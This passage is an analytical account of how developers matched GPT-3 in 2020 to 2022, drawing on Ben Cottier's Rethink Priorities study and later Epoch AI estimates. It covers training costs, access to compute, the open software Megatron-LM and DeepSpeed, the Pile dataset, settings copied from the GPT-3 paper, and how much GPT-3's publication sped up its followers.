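Twenty tokens per parameter is also too few for a model that many people will use. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, which wastes some training compute but makes up for it by using less compute on every request. Czech and colleagues write that developers of small and medium-sized models now usually do this on purpose, while the largest models often stay near the compute-optimal ratio. Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter version had about 39 tokens per parameter, estimated from its training compute. The smaller Baichuan 2 model, from 2023, had about 370, more than 200 times as many as GPT-3.

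## Cost estimates and case studies: did access to compute decide who followed?

Estimates of what OpenAI paid for GPT-3's final training run range from about $1 million to $12 million, and a run of that size needs hundreds or thousands of connected chips for weeks. Ben Cottier, who studied GPT-3's followers in 2022 for Rethink Priorities, concluded that access to compute was the main thing holding other developers back, followed by a shortage of skilled engineers. This explanation fits the volunteers and universities better than the companies, and Cottier's own later research weakened part of the case for it.

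### How Cottier did the study

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. Its core is nine case studies of language models, including GPT-3. Two of the nine, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, fell below Cottier's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A quicker survey of everything published up to September 2022 found 13 models above the threshold, including GPT-3. Cottier also interviewed or emailed about 30 people. About 17 of them had worked on large language models, and the rest researched AI governance.

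Cottier acknowledged that many of the numbers could be off by several times in either direction, that the cases all come from one narrow field, and that many conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on evidence. The study was Cottier's first major project in AI governance, and the manager who reviewed it was not an expert on the subject. Cottier also warned on the cover sheet of the accompanying database that the data were incomplete and the sources not always the most reliable ones available.

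### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost in the 2022 study

The study's main comparison is between GPT-3 and Meta's replica of it, two years later. The ranges in brackets are the ones Cottier thought 90% likely to contain the true value:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
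| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| From start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The second row is much less certain than the first. Cottier assumed, based on intuition and one expert's opinion, that a whole project takes about three times as much compute as its final run, with a range of two to five. The expert, who worked at an industry laboratory, thought that preliminary work takes at least as much compute as the final run, and that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much. EleutherAI used only about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, though Biderman told Cottier that the team had already learned a lot from smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky.

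Newer chips explain much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta used the A100, with a peak of 312 trillion. In 2022 Google's cloud service charged about the same rent for either, so the faster chip alone made each operation 2.5 times cheaper. Meta also reported getting 47% of its chips' peak speed, while the reported figure for GPT-3 is 21%. Multiplying the two gives

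(312 ÷ 125) × (47 ÷ 21) ≈ 5.6

which is most of the way to seven. Part of the second factor comes from the chip too, because the A100's larger memory lets a model fit on fewer chips.

The comparison also assumes that Meta's OPT-175B was as capable as GPT-3. In January 2023 Cottier added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B was very likely a good deal less capable overall. If so, $1.7 million underestimates the cost of matching GPT-3.

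### Later estimates are lower

Cottier then moved to Epoch AI and revised the figures twice. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treated a training run as using up part of a chip's working life. A V100 running at 35% of its peak speed for two years does about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. GPT-3's training therefore used up the working lives of about 114 chips, which Cottier priced at $1.1 million, or a little under $10,000 each. Electricity added about $167,000. The estimate leaves out servers and networking.

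Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put those back in and tried two methods. One counts the electricity and the value that the hardware loses during the run, given that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. The other multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company would have charged for them. The rental figures first appeared in the AI Index for 2024, and Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* lists several of them. The ownership figures are in a table on Epoch AI's website. All the estimates below are for the final run, in millions of dollars:

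| Model | 2022 study | 2024, rented chips | 2024, owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 4.3 | 2 |
| OPT-175B | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | – | 6.4 | 4 |
| PaLM | – | 12.4 | 3 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | – | – | 0.8 |
| Gopher | – | – | 0.6 |
| HyperCLOVA (204 billion) | – | – | 0.4 |

Gopher took more compute than GPT-3 but looks surprisingly cheap next to it because DeepMind used Google's TPUs. Cottier and colleagues think these cost Google about $5,000 each to make, while a buyer of NVIDIA's A100 paid around $15,000 in 2020. They warn that their figures for TPUs could be wrong by a factor of five either way, and those for NVIDIA's chips by a factor of three or four. The HyperCLOVA entry is even less reliable. Epoch AI dates it to September 2021, when Naver published its paper on the smaller model, and lists its compute as 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches neither of the earlier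 outside estimates.

For GPT-3, the rental estimate of $4.3 million is just below the bottom of Cottier's 2022 range. The estimated fall in cost from GPT-3 to OPT-175B is also smaller, at about threefold by either of the newer methods instead of sevenfold. A threefold fall is close to the difference in the two chips' peak speed, so less of it remains to be explained by other factors.

Two developers have disclosed enough to check these estimates. According to Meta's logbook, its cluster cost $2,500 an hour, so the 793.5-hour run cost about $1.98 million. The 2022 study's $1.7 million is the closest of the three estimates, and the ownership estimate is far too low. For BLOOM, the French grant was about €3 million and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, from which Cottier and colleagues infer a cost of about $1.2 million. Their ownership method, which gives $0.8 million to $0.9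 million, is closer to that figure than their rental method, which gives $2 million. A run of this size on A100s in 2022 probably cost between $1 million and $2 million.

The biggest revision is to the total cost of developing GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues lowered the multiplier for experiments and failed runs from 3 to 2.2, with a range of 1.2 to 4. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 added only 14% to the final run's compute, Meta's team thought its total was about double its final run, and BLOOM's smaller models took 63% of that project's compute. Combined with the lower cost estimate for the final run, the new multiplier puts the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 at about $4 million, a twelfth of the $49 million in the 2022 study.

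### Where the chips came from

| Developer | Model | Source of compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | A cluster built by Microsoft, an investor |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA | Its own supercomputer |
| DeepMind and Google | Gopher, PaLM | Google's own TPUs |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | Megatron-Turing NLG | NVIDIA's supercomputer Selene |
| Huawei | PanGu-α | Huawei's own chips, with support from the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory |
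| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Its own cluster and Peng Cheng Laboratory's |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 | Rented from Amazon |
| BigScience | BLOOM | A French public supercomputer, through a state grant |
| Tsinghua University | GLM-130B | 768 A100s from the start-up Zhipu AI |
| EleutherAI | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | Google's free TPU programme, then CoreWeave |

OpenAI also relied on another company for compute. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and built it a supercomputer.

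Owning chips mattered because buying them for a single model made no sense. Cottier and colleagues find that buying a cluster costs ten to a hundred times the value it loses in one training run. By their method, an A100 with its share of the servers and networking cost about $31,000 in 2020. Meta's 992 chips would have cost $30 million, for a run that used up less than $1 million of their value. Naver, with about $13 billion in assets, could afford a supercomputer and use it for other things afterwards.

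AI21 could not afford to buy its 800 chips, which would have cost about $25 million of the $34.5 million it had raised. Renting them for 75 days at the hourly rate in Meta's logbook, about $2.50 per chip, would have cost $3.6 million. This figure is rough, since nobody outside AI21 knows what Amazon charged or how long the work took. But it shows how a start-up could train a model of GPT-3's size on little capital.

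The companies that lent chips stood to benefit. CoreWeave planned to rent GPUs to people training large models but had no machine learning engineers to find out what those customers would need, so EleutherAI's volunteers tested the hardware for it. Google got papers that advertised its TPUs. BigScience's support came from public research agencies, GENCI and CNRS, which gave it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer.

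### Trading skill for money

A good team needs less compute, because it wastes less. Cottier turned this into a small model of what it would have taken to match GPT-3's training in 2022. At Google's list price, with every A100 running at its full theoretical speed, 3.14 × 10²³ operations would cost about $0.82 million. Nobody achieves that speed or gets everything right the first time, and few large customers pay the list price. The budget is therefore

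budget = $0.82 million × K × D ÷ U

K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, D is the share of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the share of peak speed that it gets from its chips. Cottier gave three examples:

| Team | K | D | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| A start-up with several experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
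| Four people with some experience, renting for a year | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

Rethink Priorities gives two rules of thumb that allow for uncertainty. With about $2 million for compute (range $0.5 million to $5 million), only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3. With about $10 million (range $3 million to $30 million), four people with two years of combined experience training models of at least a billion parameters could have done it.

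The last team in the table pays almost nine times as much as the first. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about two. Fewer failures and faster code, which depend mostly on skill, account for a further factor of about four. By Cottier's arithmetic, experience saves more money than owning a data centre does. But the inputs are guesses. Cottier gave the model a 70% chance of being roughly right and acknowledged that speed doesn't rise neatly with experience.

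### The case that compute was the main barrier

Cottier was 85% confident that every model above the threshold publicly built in the two years after the GPT-3 paper had the backing of a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million. Some of these companies had worked with universities or state bodies, but no university, volunteer group, very small firm or government laboratory had built such a model alone.

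That pattern is real, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. If a company has both $10 million and a machine learning team, its success can't show whether the money or the engineers were harder to get.

GLM-130B better separates the effect of compute from that of experience. Tsinghua's researchers had plenty of experience with large models. They announced that Zhipu AI had offered its chips on 26 April 2022, began training on 6 May, and presented the finished model on 4 August. They started within two weeks of getting the hardware, so they had evidently been waiting for it. BLOOM also suggests that compute was the constraint, since the work went ahead once the French state had provided the computer.

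EleutherAI is the clearest case of a group that tried to build a full-size model and ran short of chips. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50% chance that the volunteers had the necessary skill and lacked only compute. Cottier thought this too optimistic, because a larger run would have brought problems they hadn't met yet, but still put the chance above 20%. According to The Decoder, EleutherAI later said its "biggest blocker" was that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week. It was describing its work in general, so this doesn't settle what stopped the larger model.

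Training data, at least, was not the obstacle. Cottier estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw text cost about $660,000 (range $270,000 to $1.3 million), far less than the compute cost.

### The case against

Cottier guessed that thousands of companies, and most states, could have afforded a few million dollars for compute. About ten developers built a model that rivalled GPT-3. Most of the others presumably never wanted one, so the cost of compute wasn't what stopped them.

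Some organisations with the most compute were also slow to follow or stopped training early. Google had more than enough chips before GPT-3 existed, yet finished PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, apparently because it had other priorities. Cottier counted the short training of Huawei's PanGu-α as possible evidence of a tight budget, but gave equal weight to a deadline or a technical fault. Huawei moved half of the model's chips, about a thousand, to other experiments midway through training, so it was short of compute only in the sense that it preferred to use it elsewhere.

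The compute theory explains governments less well. France had a suitable supercomputer and China had several state-sponsored laboratories with large clusters, but Cottier found no state laboratory that had built such a model on its own. Governments instead let existing teams use the machines. Cottier took this as a sign that governments struggled to hire the right people, who could get better pay and more freedom in industry.

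Several of the experts Cottier consulted stressed engineering. One, who trained large models at an AI safety laboratory, thought the main bottleneck for a university was hiring engineers to write the software that splits training across many chips. Doctoral students have little reason to write this software, since that sort of work doesn't earn a doctorate. Every successful team Cottier studied had at least ten people, except possibly BLOOM's, where a few dozen people worked on the model but only about three on the engineering.

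Later estimates also put labour's share of the cost higher. In the 2022 study, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (range 3 to 81). Cottier and colleagues later estimated that staff made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing the four models they examined, among them GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Unlike the earlier study, they counted shares in the company as pay, but even without shares the figure is 19 to 33%. Energy made up only 2 to 6%. Neither comparison measures how scarce skilled staff are because, as Cottier pointed out in 2022, a university may be unable to hire a team at any salary it can pay.

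Compute therefore explains best who couldn't follow, namely volunteers and universities without a sponsor. It doesn't explain the order the companies arrived in, or why so few of those with the money tried. "Access" describes the barrier better than "cost", because many organisations could afford a million or two but could use a thousand connected chips only if they owned them, found a cloud company with enough to spare, or had a friend with access to them.

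### Cheaper to match, dearer to lead

Matching GPT-3 soon became cheaper still. Cottier used DeepMind's scaling formula to calculate that a smaller model trained on more text could reach GPT-3's loss for about $0.96 million in rented compute. With Epoch AI's corrected formula, the figure would be nearer $1.7 million. Cottier expected the drop in price to let about 100 more developers build a model like GPT-3 by August 2024, then cut the forecast to 20 because most of those who could pay would lack the talent.

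The price of building a leading model, by contrast, rose. Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, over twenty times GPT-3's. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) describes universities as effectively shut out of building such models. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million, about 250 times its estimate for GPT-3.

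## Published papers, code and data: what the followers took from others

Whether a group could follow OpenAI depended largely on its access to chips, but no follower had to invent the method alone. Naver, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and Meta all built on free training software from NVIDIA and used settings from the GPT-3 paper. Microsoft and NVIDIA got more than half of their training text from EleutherAI's volunteers. Cottier knew of no stolen or leaked model of this kind, so the followers apparently relied on what others had chosen to publish.

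| Model | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM | Microsoft's DeepSpeed | Taken from the GPT-3 paper | Text from EleutherAI's Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA (82 billion) | Yes | Not mentioned | Design, learning rates | Not mentioned |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Yes | Yes | Learning rate, batch size | Yes, share unknown |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Yes | Yes | Batch size, range for the learning rate | All of it |
| OPT-175B | Yes | Apparently not | Layers, width, most settings | 8 of the Pile's 22 sources |
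| Megatron-Turing NLG | Yes (NVIDIA's own) | Yes (Microsoft's own) | Trend for the learning rate | 11 sources, 61.5% of the training mix |

### What Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed do

NVIDIA released Megatron-LM in September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper. It began as the code for an 8-billion-parameter model that closely followed GPT-2. To split models across chips, NVIDIA's researchers made "a few targeted modifications" to ordinary transformer programs rather than building a new framework and compiler, as they explain in *Megatron-LM* (2019).

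The modifications divide the arithmetic inside each layer. In a layer's second operation, the program multiplies the tokens' numbers X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every result, and multiplies by another matrix B. Megatron-LM cuts A into a left and a right half and B into a top and a bottom half, and gives each of two chips one half of both. The result is the same as before:

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

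Since f treats every number separately, the chips can work alone until the last step, when they add their results. Attention divides similarly, so an ordinary layer needs two of these additions in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A team without Megatron-LM would have to find a split like this, write the code that passes data between chips, and check that the divided model still gives the same results as the undivided one.

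Microsoft's DeepSpeed includes a technique called ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing the running statistics for each parameter among the copies of a model, as Huawei's software did for PanGu-α. EleutherAI could hardly have trained GPT-NeoX-20B the way it did without this. Black and colleagues fitted one copy of the model on each of their 12 servers, which each had eight 40-gigabyte chips, or 320 gigabytes in total. Smith and colleagues counted 20 bytes per parameter, so 20 billion parameters would need 400 gigabytes. Eight of those 20 bytes are running statistics, and dividing them among 12 copies reduces the total to about 250 gigabytes per server, which leaves some room for intermediate results.

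Megatron-Turing NLG used DeepSpeed to run the pipeline and copy the model, and Megatron-LM to split each layer across chips. Meta combined Megatron-LM with its own sharding program. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the combination reached about 147 trillion operations a second per chip. Smith and colleagues reported at most 126 trillion for Megatron-Turing NLG.

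Besides using the layer-splitting code, Meta's Zhang and colleagues set OPT-175B's random starting values as in an NVIDIA example script whose file name refers to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Partway through training, they switched to a newer version of Megatron, which ran faster and helped keep the numbers in the network from growing too large. NVIDIA had also published a paper in 2021 on combining the different kinds of parallelism across thousands of chips. This filled a gap, because OpenAI had not explained the software it used to train GPT-3.

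Cottier overstated how easy it was to replicate GPT-3 with published code and enough money. A Brown University graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that with Megatron's code and enough money, a high school student could do it, and Cottier thought the same was true of GPT-3 once the 2021 paper was out. Meta's engineers had the code and the money, and still had to restart training by hand at least 35 times. Lieber and colleagues write that AI21 had to build its own solutions on top of packages like DeepSpeed, and that loading and saving a model of this size across many machines was itself a bottleneck. Sid Black of EleutherAI found DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM frustrating and slow to extend, but was glad to have them because Megatron-LM was "really fast".

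NVIDIA had a commercial reason to give its code away, since people who train large models buy its chips. It did not release the weights of its 8-billion-parameter model, which some of those people might have used instead of training their own. NVIDIA's and Microsoft's code mainly helped developers who were behind DeepMind and Google, because those two used Google's own software.

### The Pile

The Pile holds 825 gibibytes of text, mostly English. EleutherAI's members assembled it in their own time and without funding. GPT-3 was trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia. The Pile adds scientific papers, patents, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles, chat logs and the emails of the energy company Enron.

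Microsoft and NVIDIA chose the 11 of the Pile's sources they judged best. These made up 47% of the text the companies collected but were given more weight in training, so about 166 billion of the 270 billion training tokens came from the Pile. To add newer web pages, the companies followed a method similar to EleutherAI's. Smith and colleagues also linked to a download program by Leo Gao, an early EleutherAI member, and based their tests on EleutherAI's public test software. EleutherAI's unpaid volunteers in turn relied on the companies' code.

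AI21's white paper describes Jurassic-1's training data only as "publicly available resources", but Black and colleagues report in a footnote that the developers privately told EleutherAI they had trained the model on the Pile. This supports the doubts about Jurassic-1's lead at predicting samples from the Pile.

The Pile also had faults. Zhang and colleagues at Meta describe it as "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advise others to clean it further. They left out many of its sources, in some cases because the text made training less stable in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Some of the repetition was deliberate. EleutherAI repeated the Pile's best sources because OpenAI had done the same when training GPT-3, which was the only language model larger than 20 billion parameters when EleutherAI built the Pile.

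### Learning rates copied from GPT-3

A developer who has money for only one full-size run can't try several learning rates at that size. OpenAI had published the rates for all eight of its GPT-3 models, and the followers used them as a guide.

Naver's case is the plainest. Kim and colleagues trained six models at or near sizes that OpenAI had also used, from 137 million parameters to 13 billion, and their learning rates for all six are identical to OpenAI's. For the 82-billion-parameter model they took the rate OpenAI had used at 175 billion. EleutherAI chose a value between OpenAI's rates for 13 and 175 billion parameters, which were 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. (The paper prints 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is outside that range and presumably a slip for 0.97 × 10⁻⁴.)

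Meta also followed OpenAI's settings closely, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training, but its largest model, OPT-175B, used smaller batches and a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's. When the loss then rose sharply, lowering the learning rate helped. Meta might have had less trouble with OpenAI's rate. Microsoft and NVIDIA, who had extended OpenAI's trend to 530 billion parameters, also had to adjust their training method to reduce spikes in the loss.

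### How much time and compute this saved

Cottier estimated the effects of publishing, or not publishing, several of these things, again with 90% ranges:

| What | For whom | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, published | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of total compute saved | 1 to 20% |
| GPT-3's settings, published | EleutherAI | Two weeks saved | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Open code for training GPT-3, missing | EleutherAI | Two months lost | 1 to 6 months |
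| Open code for training GPT-3, missing | Meta | Two weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, missing | EleutherAI | Four weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |

The 8% comes from a few guesses. Cottier first supposed that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's compute. A researcher at an industry laboratory estimated about 10%, and certainly between 1 and 30%. Cottier gave the researcher's estimate three times the weight of the first guess, which gives 16%, then halved the result because a team without OpenAI's settings could have started from those of other published models. For a project like OPT-175B, Cottier put the saving at $440,000. Later evidence suggests that Meta's whole project cost about $4 million in compute, which would make 8% about $320,000.

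The time estimates are even less precise. For the second row, Rethink Priorities' summary of the study gives one month, with a range of zero to three months, while Cottier's detailed account gives two weeks. The two-month estimate for EleutherAI's code is based on the history of its software project, which started in December 2020 and ran for over a year. Cottier assumed that having GPT-3's code would have saved the volunteers much of that work, even though they would have had to adapt it to their hardware. Meta lost less time without the code because it had more engineers with more experience.

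But saving EleutherAI two months of programming would probably not have brought GPT-NeoX-20B forward by two months, because the volunteers believed by July 2021 that their code could train a full-size model, and CoreWeave's chips were not ready until the autumn. The same goes for the four weeks lost on data, because the Pile was finished long before the chips arrived. Meta could start when it liked, so a saving of two weeks on its 11-week project is more believable.

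Cottier also rated how much different resources had helped followers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Open training software got a 5, and the details scattered through many research papers got a 4. Open datasets and smaller open models each got a 3. Cottier calls the combined effect a "diffusion cascade". No single publication was enough for anyone to rebuild GPT-3, but each one reduced what the next team had to work out.

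### Publicity in July 2020

Rethink Priorities thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more to speed up its followers than either donated compute or open software. The publicity came weeks after the paper, which OpenAI had written to avoid hype and released without the blog post it usually published for major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their peak until 11 July 2020, more than six weeks after publication, and reached that peak in the week of 19 July.

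Then people outside OpenAI began to show what they had done with the API. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned GPT-3. Around 20 July, people were posting about 900 every three hours. The tweets that drew the most attention came from early users who had got GPT-3 to write working computer code, which was much easier to appreciate than tables of benchmark scores.

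As a share of all Google searches, interest was highest in China. South Korea came second, with about a third of China's level, and the United States 17th, with about a tenth. Google's search engine is blocked in mainland China, so the Chinese figure reflects a small and unusual group of users. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of a link with Huawei and Naver, the Chinese and South Korean companies that announced the first models of GPT-3's size.

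The timing fits better, since EleutherAI started in July 2020 and Naver's project in September. But both could equally have been responding to the paper itself, and Cottier was very uncertain whether the excitement had changed any particular laboratory's plans.

### What DeepMind and Google already knew

DeepMind and Google had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published its work. Rethink Priorities concludes that they were "bottlenecked by the insight" of how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with size. The interviews support a weaker version of that conclusion.

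DeepMind was already scaling up its models when GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that it wanted them for alignment research, both to communicate with people and to develop methods in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems. Irving did not make clear whether the "organizational push" from GPT-3 came from inside knowledge of the model, the paper or the publicity. Some people at DeepMind already had the idea of scaling up, and GPT-3 probably won them support from the rest of the company.

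Google had also used a lot of compute to train language models. Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of GPT-3's compute, but had only 2.6 billion parameters. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked on language models there, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether this would have been a priority. Turc didn't find GPT-3 surprising, only "impressive from an engineering point of view".

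Google described LaMDA, a successor to Meena for conversation, in January 2022. LaMDA-PT, the version before fine-tuning for dialogue, has 137 billion parameters and meets Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model. PaLM followed in April 2022. A staff member at an AI lab that Cottier does not name, possibly Google itself, thought Google had held PaLM back for a couple of months. Google released neither model that year. Turc said that ethical concerns were the main reason for keeping LaMDA private, and that Google was very sceptical of putting generative models even into its own products. With those doubts, Google had less reason to hurry than a company that planned to sell access.

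Another researcher, who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory, thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. The researcher said that several groups were training larger models every few months, but that it wasn't clear to everyone that size was the main factor.

### Eleven months early, and six months faster

Cottier tried to turn such impressions into numbers, first by asking when someone following the field in early 2020 would have expected a model like GPT-3. Three estimates went into the answer:

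| Basis | Expected after GPT-3's publication (months) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trends in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| Unusually large models, at ten times the trend | 2 | 50% |
| The safety researcher's remark | 12 | 20% |
| Weighted average | 11 | |

The first row averages five trend lines, each drawn through a different selection of earlier models. These lines reach GPT-3's level of compute between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3 was published. The 75-month figure comes from a few scattered points, and leaving it out lowers the overall result to about nine months.

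The choice of weights matters more, because the estimates in the first two rows differ by almost two years. Cottier acknowledged that the second row, for unusually large models, is the most relevant to the question. Cottier gives the combined estimate a range of 5 to 17 months, but says the range should be wider because the first two rows use the same data.

To estimate how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google, Cottier started from these 11 months and cut them to six, because Turc hadn't been surprised and because the compute trends don't fully capture the leading laboratories' growing interest in large language models since 2018. Cottier knew almost nothing about either company's plans at the time, and so widened the range to 1 to 18 months. The six-month estimate is an informed guess adjusted from another guess. It supports the view that GPT-3 probably sped these companies up, but is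 weak evidence of how much.

### What secrecy would have delayed

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's results but none of its settings, DeepMind and Google would have lost little, since they had the staff to find good settings themselves. AI21 and EleutherAI would have lost more, because neither could afford many failed runs. Even so, by Cottier's estimates, a follower would have lost some weeks and perhaps a tenth of its compute.

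Hiding GPT-3 altogether would have mattered more, unless someone else was about to build the same thing. There are some signs that others were close. DeepMind was already scaling up, and OpenAI staff worried that a competitor might publish first. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling law in January 2020, and a laboratory with experience of GPT-2-size models could just about have used it to build a rival by May.

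Cottier argues, however, that the rivals probably started after seeing GPT-3, because nobody announced a comparable model for a year and most such projects take well under a year. A developer with a nearly finished model might have held it back to add something new, but Cottier would have expected that to take less than six months, and nothing appeared in that time. The lack of announcements does not rule out an earlier start, because DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not announce it for a year, and another laboratory could have had a model that it never announced.

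Rethink Priorities estimates that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have taken six months, with a range of 1 to 18, to reach either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws. This is the same guess and range it gives for DeepMind and Google. Counting from May 2020 would put the first rival in November, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher with the help of both papers, so it makes more sense to add the six months to Gopher's actual completion date of December 2020. DeepMind would then have finished in June 2021, or between January 2021 and June 2022 using the full range.

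Smaller developers would probably have lost more than six months. EleutherAI, which came together to rebuild GPT-3, and Meta's OPT project, which set out to match it, would have had no target. Without EleutherAI there would have been no Pile, and Microsoft and NVIDIA would have had to collect the text they took from it themselves. AI21 would have had to choose its own settings for a model that no one had shown to be worth the money.

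OpenAI probably couldn't have kept such a secret for long. The demonstrations that made GPT-3 famous came from customers of its API, so real secrecy would have meant giving up the product. Rumours also spread. In early 2020 the journalist Karen Hao described a secret OpenAI project that sounds like the image generator DALL-E, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. Staff also left for other labs. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind at about the time that, by Cottier's estimate, GPT-3 finished training. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Jared Kaplan, who were lead authors on the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and already knew what the papers contained.
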